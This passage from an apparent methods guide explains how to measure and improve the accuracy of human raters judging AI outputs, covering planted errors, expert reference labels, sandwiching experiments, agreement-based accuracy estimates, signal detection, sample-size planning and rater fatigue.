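McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used planted errors to train and test an OpenAI model that criticizes code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers also asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this. Other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code. The AI critics caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did.

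The person who plants an error should probably not grade the reviews, because contractors typically rated their own bug descriptions more generously than independent contractors did.

Planted errors may also differ from the errors models make. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more severe on average, and harder to spot, than natural bugs that raters had already caught. But a test made only of errors that someone has caught is too easy, because it leaves out the errors everyone misses.

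A rater who calls every answer flawed will catch every planted error, so the developer also needs to measure false alarms. That requires answers without mistakes, and it is hard to be sure an answer has none. McAleese and colleagues' critic found hundreds of errors in training data that raters had marked "flawless." Showing raters the original beside the altered copy avoids this problem, because any other mistakes appear in both. But raters can then find the error by looking for where the texts differ, which is easier than judging two separate answers.

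### Experts and later outcomes

For open-ended work, developers can test raters against the verdicts of people with more skill, time or tools. Jain and colleagues, for example, had three trained fact-checkers judge Gemini's sentences. The researchers discarded every sentence that at least one fact-checker thought didn't need assessing. This probably made the labels more dependable, but it also removed some borderline sentences like those raters see in ordinary work.

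Experts should form their own view before they see anyone else's, because people's labels can shift toward an AI's suggestion even when it is wrong. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and made an initial judgment before reading the AI's analysis. The engineers considered 34.1 percent of the benchmark broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 27.4 percent. Even careful reviewers can disagree about how many errors an answer key contains.

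Experts can also disagree with decisions that people in the same role have already made. METR gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without saying where the changes came from. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of them, although on average they rated the changes as about 90 percent of the way to being acceptable. METR attributes part of this disagreement to subjective standards. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious.

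Later outcomes, such as whether a project accepted a change, can also serve as reference labels. They come from real decisions and events instead of opinions given for a study, but METR's result suggests that another reviewer would often have decided differently. Outcomes are more useful when people are unlikely to disagree about them, such as whether it rained or whether a program crashed. But many outcomes arrive too late to help, and they usually exist only for outputs that someone used. Luck also affects outcomes, so a patient can follow good medical advice and still get worse.

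### Scoring non-experts with an aid

Developers increasingly want to know whether an aid can help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a test called sandwiching, because the AI model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. It works as follows:

1. Researchers choose a task that the model can do better than non-experts but worse than experts.
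2. Non-experts work with the model, without any help from the experts.
3. Experts judge how well the non-experts did.

The experts don't use the aid themselves, so its mistakes can't get into the reference labels that way.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simpler version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, either from exams in many subjects or about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult. They could chat with an AI model for one set of questions but not for another. Five people did each task, but the researchers excluded one person from each group who did far better than the others without the model.

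| | Exam questions | Story questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy alone | 57% | 49% |
| Accuracy with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Best accuracy of the model alone | 66% | 67% |
| Average confidence alone | 54% | 38% |
| Average confidence with the model | 80% | 75% |

Confidence rose sharply on both tasks, and only the answer keys show how much of the increase was justified. On the exam questions, people went from underestimating their accuracy by about 3 points to overestimating it by about 5. On the story questions, their underestimate shrank from about 11 points to about 2. The researchers also combined participants' answers, weighting them by confidence. The combined confidence reached its maximum of 99 percent on 84 exam questions, but only 81 percent of those answers were right.

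The participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model. Raters rarely see the correct answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two more recent studies of the same general problem, in which human judges work with an AI system that is usually but not always right.

As models improve, it becomes harder to find experts who outperform them. Cotra suggests that an aid that works across several tasks and levels of ability has a good chance of still working once models are better than any expert. That is reasonable, but sandwiching can't test it, because no expert would then be good enough to do the scoring.

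Experts with only partial knowledge can still help. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate accuracy when experts can only say that a particular option is wrong. Suppose a question has K options and the expert is equally likely to rule out any of the wrong ones. Then

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of answers that match the ruled-out option)

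If experts rule out one wrong option on each four-option question, and raters' wrong answers are spread evenly across the three wrong options, a third of those answers will match the ruled-out one. So if 10 percent of raters' answers match it, about 30 percent are wrong. But if experts mostly rule out absurd options that raters also avoid, this method will overstate raters' accuracy.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

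How often raters agree is a poor substitute for reference labels, because a display that misleads everyone in the same way raises agreement. If each rater using a plain display has an independent 75 percent chance of being right on every item, two raters will agree 62.5 percent of the time.

Now suppose the developer adds a summary of each answer. On 70 percent of items the summary is sound, and 90 percent of raters are right. On the other 30 percent it leaves out the sentence with the mistake, and only 10 percent are right. Accuracy falls to 66 percent, but two raters now agree 82 percent of the time.

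In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more sophisticated way to use agreement, which estimates each rater's accuracy without any reference labels:

1. Guess the correct answer to each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as true, and estimate how often each rater gives each answer when a particular answer is correct.
3. Use these rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be correct, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate.
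4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The method assumes that, once the correct answer to an item is fixed, raters make their errors independently. With two possible answers, and raters who are equally accurate on both, it is easy to see how agreement can then reveal accuracy. Raters 1 and 2, with accuracies a₁ and a₂, agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

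Let c₁₂ = 2A₁₂ − 1. The equation then simplifies to c₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1). With a third rater, there are three such equations for three unknown accuracies, and

(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

If raters 1 and 2 agree 62 percent of the time, 1 and 3 agree 56 percent, and 2 and 3 agree 54 percent, then c₁₂ is .24, c₁₃ is .12 and c₂₃ is .08. This gives (2a₁ − 1)² = .36, so rater 1 is right 80 percent of the time, assuming that raters do better than chance. Raters 2 and 3 are right 70 and 60 percent of the time.

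The method fails with the misleading summaries, because they lead raters to make the same errors on the same items:

| Display | Agreement | Dawid–Skene estimate of accuracy | True accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 62.5% | 75% | 75% |
| With summaries | 82% | 90% | 66% |

The estimate rises by 15 points while accuracy falls by 9. The method actually measures how often raters give the popular answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Adding more raters wouldn't help, but reliable reference labels for 100 randomly chosen items would probably expose the problem, because raters would get about 66 of them right instead of 90.

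Raters often make the same errors. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, single raters were right 75.1 percent of the time, and each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average. If every rating had the same independent chance of being right, a majority vote of five would be right about 90 percent of the time. The majority vote was actually right 80.6 percent of the time. Some sentences were probably hard for nearly everyone, so the ratings would not fit that assumption even if nothing in the interface misled people.

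Using AI models as extra raters may not solve this. *M2F* (2026), which also describes a system for translating mathematics into Lean, relies on people to check that the translations are faithful, because AI reviewers may share the same weaknesses. More elaborate versions of Dawid and Skene's method can allow for hard items or raters who tend to err together, but they need further assumptions about how the errors arise.

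### Mistakes in the reference labels

Suppose each item has two possible answers, raters have a true accuracy of a, and the reference label is wrong with probability e, independently of the raters' errors. A rater's answer matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The difference between two interfaces shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e:

| Share of reference labels that are wrong | Measured accuracy, interface A (truly 80%) | Measured accuracy, interface B (truly 70%) | Gap |
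| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 10% | 74% | 66% | 8 points |
| 20% | 68% | 62% | 6 points |

Independent errors in the reference labels shrink the measured gap between two interfaces, but on average they don't change which one scores higher. A developer who knows e can reverse the formula to estimate true accuracy. For example, raters in the main DxHF study matched the reference labels 66.3 percent of the time with DxHF and 61.6 percent with the plain display. If 20 percent of those labels were wrong at random, true accuracy would be about 77 and 69 percent, and the gap would grow from 4.7 to 7.8 points.

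The 20 percent figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured the error rate for those items. The study used just ten pairs of answers, so one wrong label would affect the scores of all 160 raters.

### Reference labels from earlier raters

The more serious concern with the DxHF study is that Shi and colleagues took its reference labels from HH-RLHF, for which crowdworkers had compared whole answers side by side. The study therefore measured how well DxHF helps people reproduce the choices of earlier raters who used a plain display. If those raters missed certain errors, a tool would score lower for exposing those errors.

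Suppose the labels are wrong on 20 of 100 items because the plain display hides the mistake:

| | Plain display | New tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments on the 80 soundly labeled items | 60 | 64 |
| Correct judgments on the 20 wrongly labeled items | 4 | 12 |
| True accuracy | 64% | 76% |
| Judgments that match the labels | 76% | 72% |

The new tool is 12 points more accurate than the plain display but appears 4 points worse because some items are labeled wrongly. A correct judgment on those items counts as a mistake, and raters with the plain display rarely judge those items correctly.

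This kind of bias would work against DxHF, which still beat the plain display, so the real benefit could be larger than the study found. But bias could also have favored DxHF. The tool highlights the claims most relevant to the user's question, which may have drawn attention to whatever made answers popular with the earlier crowdworkers, whether or not those answers were better. Shi and colleagues say the tool brought responses closer to the consensus view, and they acknowledge that it might introduce its own bias. Their result is good evidence that an interface can change judgments in a consistent direction, but weaker evidence that it makes them more correct.

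A developer could avoid this circularity by giving experts full access to sources and having them label the items without using either interface or seeing any rater's choice.

### Matters of taste and value

The DxHF raters chose the answer they found more helpful, and the researchers counted the choice as wrong if it differed from the earlier choice. This is a questionable way to score a preference, because two people can read the same pair of answers carefully and disagree if one wants detail and the other wants brevity.

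Accuracy works best as a measure when a task has an explicit goal. Khayat, Karimzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *The Validity, Generalizability and Feasibility of Summative Evaluation Methods in Visual Analytics*, note that tools without one need extra work to define a valid goal before anyone can evaluate them. Accuracy is harder still to apply to disputes about values. One commenter on Cotra's post objected that sandwiching avoids such disputes, because people mostly agree on the standards for judging something like medical advice.

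When no single answer is correct, developers can still check, for example, whether raters make the same choice when they see a pair of answers again weeks later. Low consistency suggests that the interface, the rater's mood or chance is affecting the result. High consistency doesn't prove that a choice reflects what the rater values, since someone who always picks the answer on the left would also be consistent. Swapping the two sides the second time would reveal this habit.

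A developer can also compare a rater's quick choice with the same rater's considered judgment, made later with more time and with arguments for both answers. This can catch mistakes, such as choosing a friendly reply without noticing an insult in its last line. The developer shouldn't show raters their first choice, because they may defend it, as raters in Wu's experiment defended choices they had never made. The arguments also need to be balanced, because one-sided arguments could lead raters to the judgment the developer wanted.

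A developer can also check whether the interface preserves real disagreement. Suppose that after careful thought 60 percent of people prefer a brief answer and 40 percent a detailed one. If an interface produces a split of 90 to 10, agreement between two raters will rise from 52 to 82 percent, but the labels won't match what people want. A majority vote would erase the remaining disagreement. Keeping every rater's choice lets the developer compare the full split with people's considered judgments.

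Matching considered judgment is arguably a form of accuracy. People can be wrong about what they would prefer on reflection, so their answers can be right or wrong, and accuracy is calculated the same way as for factual questions. Jain and colleagues go further, saying that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human preferences. That may be true of people's settled preferences, but it doesn't make every choice they make in an interface correct, as the example of the missed insult shows.

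In practice, it seems better to report "agreement with considered judgment" than to call it "accuracy", because the target depends partly on how the developer asks for it. Different ways of encouraging reflection could produce different considered judgments, and there may be no further fact about which is right. A reader who sees "90 percent accuracy" would also reasonably assume that raters had judged something true or false, while "agreement with considered judgment" gives the same information without inviting that assumption. Many items mix fact and taste, as when maintainers judge both whether code works and whether it is well written. Asking about each separately would let a developer score only the factual answers for accuracy.

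## Running a trial of a feedback interface

A developer can test which of two interfaces produces more accurate judgments by giving comparable groups of raters the same items on each and scoring their answers against reference labels. The result can depend heavily on how many items contain errors, how many different items there are, and how much practice the raters have had.

In the hypothetical trial below, raters accept or reject AI answers based on whether they contain a factual error. The current interface, A, has an automatic checker that highlights doubtful sentences. The developer is considering replacing A with B, which has no checker but shows relevant source passages beside each answer.

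### Setting up the trial

The developer could proceed as follows:

1. State the decision and the primary outcome. The developer will switch to B if it raises accuracy by at least 3 percentage points on the usual mix of answers, provided that raters still catch at least 60 percent of the flawed ones.
2. Choose the items. The developer draws 200 flawed and 200 sound answers from recent work and adds 40 known hard cases, such as planted errors that most raters missed in the past. Scores on the hard cases stay separate, because they would make ordinary work look harder than it is.
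3. Assign raters at random. Of 320 raters, half use A and half use B. Each rater sees a random selection of the items in random order.
4. Hide the hypothesis. Raters learn how to use their interface, but not which one is new, which one the developer hopes will win, or how many answers are flawed.
5. Record every judgment, with the rater's confidence and the time taken. Raters who reject an answer also mark the error.
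6. Repeat the work over four sessions on different days, each with 20 ordinary answers and two hard ones.
7. Ask about comfort last, once nothing raters say about the interface can affect their judgments.

A trial like this produces many measures, and some will probably favor B by chance. Choosing the primary outcome beforehand stops the developer from picking one that favors B later. The 3-point threshold should be the smallest gain that would justify switching. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* similarly advises radiology researchers to plan, ideally, around the smallest difference that matters clinically.

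Only about 10 percent of the answers in this developer's everyday work are flawed. The trial raises this to 50 percent because it would otherwise collect few judgments of flawed answers. Radiology studies also do this. For example, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* had 17 readers and 500 cases, half of them malignant. But experts must check about 2,000 ordinary answers to find 200 flawed ones, so a developer with a smaller budget may have to plant some of the errors.

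Asking raters to mark the error shows whether they rejected an answer for the right reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar check to AI models that audited other models' recommendations. In 98 percent of correct rejections, the auditor named the requirement that the recommendation had violated.

The developer could instead have every rater use both interfaces, with half starting on each, as Shi and colleagues did in the DxHF study. This removes differences in skill between the two groups, so the trial needs fewer raters. But raters who have grown used to checking sources with B may keep doing so with A. They may also remember their first judgment if they see the same item twice. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, readers in radiology trials often wait at least a month before seeing the same case again.

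When separate groups test the two interfaces, raters can say how comfortable their own interface was but not which one they prefer. To learn their preference, the developer can let them try the other interface after they have answered the comfort questions.

Dropouts can distort the comparison. Suppose 120 of B's raters are 80 percent accurate and the other 40 are 60 percent accurate, for an average of 75 percent. If those 40 find B tedious and quit, the average rises to 80 percent although nobody judges better. Excluding people for poor effort can have the same effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, counted only participants who completed at least 200 judgments, and Shi and colleagues excluded people who spent less than ten seconds on a response. Both rules are reasonable, but they can favor whichever interface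 leads more of its careless raters to quit or rush. The developer should report how many raters each interface lost and how accurate they had been.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

Rejecting a flawed answer is a hit, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. Suppose raters using A catch 80 percent of the flawed answers but also reject 30 percent of the sound ones, while raters using B catch 65 percent and reject 10 percent. If f is the share of answers that are flawed, then

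accuracy = f × (hit rate) + (1 − f) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

| | Interface A | Interface B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 80% | 65% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 10% |
| Accuracy if 50% of answers are flawed | 75% | 77.5% |
| Accuracy if 10% of answers are flawed | 71% | 87.5% |

B is slightly more accurate in the trial and much more accurate on the usual mix of answers. A would be more accurate only if more than about 57 percent of answers were flawed.

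But a rater who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90 percent on the usual mix, higher than raters scored with either interface, so the developer also requires raters to catch at least 60 percent of the flawed answers.

One kind of mistake may also do more harm than the other. In every 1,000 answers, of which 100 are flawed, raters using B miss 15 more flaws than raters using A but wrongly reject 180 fewer sound answers. A is the better choice only if missing a flaw is more than 12 times as harmful as rejecting a sound answer.

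Raters may catch more flaws because they have become better at telling flawed answers from sound ones, or merely because they have become more suspicious. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each answer gives the rater some impression of how wrong it is, and that the rater rejects it if the impression exceeds a threshold. The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impression from flawed answers and the average from sound ones, in standard deviations:

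d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve below which that proportion lies, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. The formula assumes that both sets of impressions are bell-shaped and equally spread. For A, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.37. For B, it is 0.39 − (−1.28), or 1.67.

Raters using A therefore catch more flaws because they reject more answers, both flawed and sound, and they are worse at telling the two apart. If raters using B lowered their threshold for rejecting an answer until they also caught 80 percent of flaws, the formula implies that they would reject about 20 percent of sound answers, compared with 30 percent for A.

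(If raters choose between two answers, the developer can count choosing the left one as a hit when it is better and as a false alarm when it is worse, then divide the result by √2. If a rater has a perfect hit rate on N flawed answers, z is infinite, and a common fix is to use 1 − 1/(2N) instead.)

Looking only at hits has misled researchers before. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (2023), reanalyzed five studies of online games meant to teach people to spot misinformation. When the true and fake items were comparable, playing made people more inclined to call any news false but no better at telling true from fake.

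The information an interface displays can also change how readily raters reject an item. Chen and colleagues gave AI auditors increasingly long accounts of how a recommendation had been checked, while keeping the recommendation and the evidence the same. The auditors caught nearly every planted error throughout, but one of them went from rejecting 58 percent of correct recommendations to 96 percent. People may react differently from AI models, but a trial that used only flawed items would have missed this problem.

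### When flaws are rare

Raters may behave differently when 10 percent of answers are flawed than when half are, but the accuracy figures for the usual mix assume they behave the same way. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images had one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

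Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (an effect of 1.80 standard deviations), but their sensitivity, d′, did not change significantly (0.13). Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average shift may be too high. Still, d′ from a trial with many flawed answers will probably carry over to everyday work better than the hit and false-alarm rates.

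Suppose raters using either interface raise their threshold by half a standard deviation when flaws become rare. Raters using A would then catch 63 percent of flaws, reject 15 percent of sound answers, and be 83 percent accurate overall. Raters using B would be 91 percent accurate but catch only 45 percent of flaws, so B would fail the developer's test.

The size of the shift is hard to predict for raters. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people learned after every trial whether they were right, which raters seldom do. They also describe classification tasks without feedback in which people became more willing to report a rare category. The developer should therefore test both interfaces again with 10 percent of answers flawed. If raters using B catch 62 percent of flaws and reject 9 percent of sound answers in this check, while A's rates stay the same, B narrowly passes.

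If raters receive feedback, it must be the same on both interfaces. When Epping and colleagues made half of the feedback images positive instead of a fifth, participants missed fewer positives and raised more false alarms, whichever response format they used.

### Results when the aid is right and wrong

A's checker is an aid, so the developer should also separate the answers it judged correctly from those it didn't. Suppose the trial gives these results:

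| Answers | What the checker did | Share of these answers | Rejected by raters using A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed | Highlighted the error | 75% | 95% |
| Flawed | Highlighted nothing | 25% | 35% |
| Sound | Highlighted something anyway | 40% | 60% |
| Sound | Highlighted nothing | 60% | 10% |

These figures produce the overall rates of 80 and 30 percent. Suppose raters using B, who judged the same answers, caught 60 percent of the flaws that the checker missed, compared with 35 percent for raters using A. This would suggest that raters using A assume an answer is sound if the checker hasn't marked it. False warnings also cause four-fifths of A's false alarms, so A might beat B if its checker raised fewer of them. The overall scores would not have revealed either problem.

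A third group with neither the checker nor the source passages would show whether these aids help at all. The developer could also combine that group's judgments with the checker's results afterwards. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. If an unaided person and the AI agreed, their answer was accepted, and if not, a second unaided person decided. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 points on average.

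The main reason was that people relied too little on the AI. When it disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time. They kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time when the AI's advice was wrong, but the AI was right in 77 percent of cases overall. Using a second person also adds work, since one was needed in 22 to 49 percent of cases across the datasets.

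### Accuracy per hour

Suppose a judgment takes 60 seconds with A and 100 seconds with B. With the usual mix of answers and the original hit and false-alarm rates, an hour with A yields about 43 correct judgments and 17 wrong ones, while an hour with B yields about 32 correct and 4 or 5 wrong. A therefore scores higher on correct judgments per hour, but only because that measure counts a wrong label as no worse than a missing one.

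A fairer comparison gives each answer the same amount of rater time with both interfaces. In five minutes, raters can make five judgments with A or three with B. If raters' errors were independent, a majority vote would be 85 percent accurate with A and 95 percent with B. If half of the answers were flawed, however, the vote would be 89 percent accurate with A and 85 percent with B, even though a single judgment is more accurate with B. Real errors overlap, so voting would help less than this, but the developer should still decide how many labels each answer will get before choosing an interface.

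### How many raters

The DxHF study found accuracies of 61.6 and 66.3 percent. Suppose a developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size with the usual 5 percent significance level. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, the number of independent judgments needed for each interface is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The result is about 1,630.

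Twenty judgments by one rater are not independent, because some raters are more accurate than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike one rater's results are than those of different raters. If each rater makes m judgments, the developer should multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each rater makes 20 judgments and the correlation among a rater's judgments is .05, the trial needs 1.95 times as many judgments as it would if they were independent. That comes to about 3,180 judgments per interface, or 160 raters in each group. If the correlation is .10, the trial needs about 236 raters in each group. A small pilot can give a rough estimate of the correlation.

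Asking each rater for more judgments reduces the number of raters needed only up to a point. With 100 judgments each, the developer would still need about 97 raters per group, and they would make three times as many judgments in total. With a correlation of .05, the developer would need at least about 82 raters per group, however many judgments each one made.

Many evaluations of language systems are small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that the most common design at one major conference, with three workers and 100 items, could reliably detect only large differences, typically a fifth of the rating scale or more. In simulations with a fixed number of judgments, *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found that studies were much less likely to detect a difference when only a few people did the judging.

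Even 160 raters per group may be too few, because the 4.7-point gain in the DxHF study could be an overestimate. That study collected 800 judgments per interface. If these had been independent, a true gain of 4.7 points would have reached statistical significance only about half the time, though having each rater use both interfaces probably improved the odds. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) explains that small studies tend to get published when they happen to find a large effect. If the true gain is 3 points, the developer needs about 4,060 independent judgments per interface, two and a half times as many as for a gain of 4.7 points.

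The developer's own trial also needs enough flawed answers to compare hit rates. Distinguishing a hit rate of 80 percent from one of 65 percent takes about 135 independent judgments of flawed answers per interface. Each interface therefore needs about 270 judgments in total if half of the answers are flawed, and about 1,350 if one in ten is.

### Why items are a sample too

The developer wants to know how B will perform on answers that raters haven't seen yet. The answers in a trial are therefore a sample, just as the raters are, and B may help much more with some answers than with others.

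Suppose the gain from B varies between items with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With k items chosen at random, the average gain has a standard error of at least 15/√k, however many raters take part. For ten items that is 4.7 points, as large as the gain in the DxHF study, so ten items are too few to show that a gain of that size would extend to other items. For 400 items it is 0.75 points.

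The ten DxHF items also came from a narrow range. Shi and colleagues removed answers with fewer than five sentences, pairs that differed by more than 30 words, and questions that required specialist knowledge. These choices made the comparison cleaner, but a developer whose raters judge medical answers of very different lengths can't assume the result applies to those answers.

To allow for both kinds of sampling, the developer can use a mixed-effects model. For rater i and item j, with x equal to 0 for A and 1 for B,

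log-odds of a correct judgment = b₀ + b₁x + uᵢ + wⱼ + sⱼx

Here b₁ is the average benefit of B, uᵢ reflects the rater's skill, wⱼ reflects how easy the item is, and sⱼ is the extra benefit B has on that item. If every rater uses both interfaces, the model can also include a term for how much each rater benefits. A model without the sⱼ term assumes the benefit is the same for every item, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

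No simple formula gives the right sample size for such a model, so researchers usually simulate many trials and count how many detect the effect. Brysbaert and Stevens warn that a study with too few items can need infinitely many people. Spreading judgments over more items is therefore usually better than collecting more judgments on each, although every new item needs a reference label. If a developer repeats the trial, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using new items, and often more of them, in case the original result depended on peculiarities of the old set.

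### Practice and fatigue

Raters may use an interface for months, but a single session shows only how they do when it is new. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, source quotations helped at first but made no significant difference once raters had more practice. Suppose the developer's trial shows the opposite pattern:

| Accuracy | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
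| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interface A | 76% | 75% | 75% | 74% |
| Interface B | 74% | 77% | 79% | 80% |

A trial of one session would have shown A slightly ahead. By the fourth session, raters have learned to use the source passages, and B leads by 6 points. Accuracy with A may be falling because raters have begun to rely on the checker, or because they are bored. The developer could test for fatigue by comparing accuracy at the beginning and end of each session, which should last about as long as a normal shift.

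Four sessions with 320 raters would take more than 600 hours of rating, so a developer might reasonably run a one-session trial first and continue only if its results are promising. A pilot in everyday work could follow. Khayat and colleagues cite an argument that no single study can maximize precision, realism and generalizability at once, which is a good reason not to rely on the controlled trial alone.

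### Training a model on each set of labels

If the labels are for training, the developer also needs to know which set produces the better model. The developer can train one copy of a model on labels from A and another on labels from B, with both sets collected using the same amount of rater time. Both copies then judge new answers, and the developer compares their judgments with reference labels that came from neither interface, to avoid favoring either one. Training each copy several times shows how much of the difference is due to chance.

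Epping and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 290 people who looked for cancerous cells in medical images. Some answered yes or no, and others used a slider to give a probability. When a fifth of the feedback images were cancerous, individuals missed about 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells with either format. But averaging nine people's answers for each image led to far fewer misses with probabilities than with yes-or-no answers. Image classifiers trained on the averaged probabilities also missed fewer cancerous cells than those trained on the yes-or-no answers.

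Scoring each person's answer as right or wrong discarded useful information about doubt that the probabilities preserved. A developer who looked only at individual misses would have concluded the two formats were about equally good. The experiment used images with clear medical labels, so it doesn't show how large the benefit would be for judgments of text.

The classifiers didn't reproduce all of the errors in their training labels. Those trained on yes-or-no answers missed 24 percent of the cancerous cells, while their labels had missed 28 percent. So a difference in label accuracy can shrink during training. If the model trained on the more accurate labels is no better, the extra rater time may not be worth paying for.

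### Making the decision

Suppose the model trained on B's labels is also more accurate, but raters find A more comfortable, giving it an average of 78 on the System Usability Scale, compared with 66 for B. B has met the conditions the developer set in advance, so the developer should switch to it and then try to make it easier to use.

If the difference in accuracy is unclear, the confidence interval shows whether the trial was large enough to rule out a difference that matters. An interval from −1 to +1 points rules out any difference that this developer cares about, so the developer can choose an interface based on comfort and cost. An interval from −6 to +8 means the trial was too small, and a strong preference among raters doesn't make up for that.

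| Accuracy with the new interface | Comfort with the new interface | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better | Better | Switch, and check accuracy again after raters have had more practice |
| Better | Worse | Switch if the gain justifies the extra time and raters can keep up the work; fix what they dislike and retest accuracy after each change |
| Worse | Better | Keep the old interface; add the features raters liked one at a time and test whether each lowers accuracy |
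| Worse | Worse | Keep the old interface |

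## What ratings of ease, confidence and preference can be used for

A developer who measures accuracy directly should still ask raters about their experience. Raters can explain what is wrong with an interface, and their well-being matters regardless of how accurate their labels are. Their confidence can also help the developer decide which labels to check again. Replacing accuracy tests with comfort ratings would require much stronger evidence than the published studies of feedback interfaces provide.

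### Faults, workarounds and welfare

If accuracy falls by five points after a redesign, the developer can't tell why from the score alone. A rater might reveal the cause by mentioning that the source panel covers half of the second answer on a small screen. Complaints also take little effort to collect, and Sauro's usability data suggest that they are often justified.

Raters may work around a step they find pointless, so asking them which steps seem useless is an easy way to find out which ones they are likely to skip. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) required crowdworkers to give a label, their confidence and a short written explanation for each item. The interface blocked copying to make it harder to hand the task to an AI model, but the researchers still rejected 49.2 percent of the submissions, often because the explanation was meaningless or obviously pasted in. These workers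 may not have disliked the interface, though, and some probably just wanted to be paid quickly.

Some raters have to read graphic descriptions of violence, abuse or suicide. They may become seriously distressed while still labeling this material accurately for months, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem. Developers should therefore ask about distress separately from usability, and in confidence, because raters may fear losing work if they admit to it. They should also let raters skip items or change tasks without losing pay. These measures are worth taking for the raters' sake, even if they don't improve the labels, though they might.

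### Fatigue over long periods

Tired raters don't always do worse work. The clearest example of a decline is in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), in which three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from .92 in the first main batch to .60 in the seventh. Two of them also began giving the same label many times in a row, which can be a sign of inattention.

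Fatigue may not be the main reason. Agreement was .98 on tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of one another, and .65 when the labels were more than a day apart. The time between labels grew as deadlines and exams approached. The students couldn't see one another's labels, but those who worked at the same time may have discussed the tweets, which would raise agreement without necessarily making the labels more accurate.

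Two much larger studies found little or no decline. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analyzed nine million annotations by online workers over three to nine months. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy fell from 97.9 to 96.6 percent for describing images and from 88.4 to 87.5 percent for writing questions and answers about them. These figures exclude workers who became tired and quit early.

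The raters who drop out may be the weaker ones. When Hata and colleagues randomly assigned workers to stricter or more lenient standards, workers didn't change the quality of their work, but weaker workers tended to leave when the standard was strict. A developer can quickly estimate how accurate departing raters were, because a worker's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percent.

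*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in routine screening. The experts detected cancer as well after 200 cases without a long break as at the start. They also called back fewer women for further tests (3.2 percent instead of 4.7 percent), apparently because they had become more reluctant to do so rather than better at telling cancers from harmless features. The experts chose their own breaks and may have stopped when they felt tired, so the result supports letting raters choose theirs, but it doesn't show that raters on a compulsory eight-hour shift would stay as accurate.

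All three studies looked for fatigue in people's work rather than in what they said about it. A rater's report of tiredness is therefore a reason to compare their accuracy early and late in a shift, but it isn't evidence that the labels are bad. Metz and colleagues include exhaustion in their formal description of the conditions under which people give feedback, and a developer could record it with each batch of labels to make this comparison easier.

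### Using confidence to choose what to check

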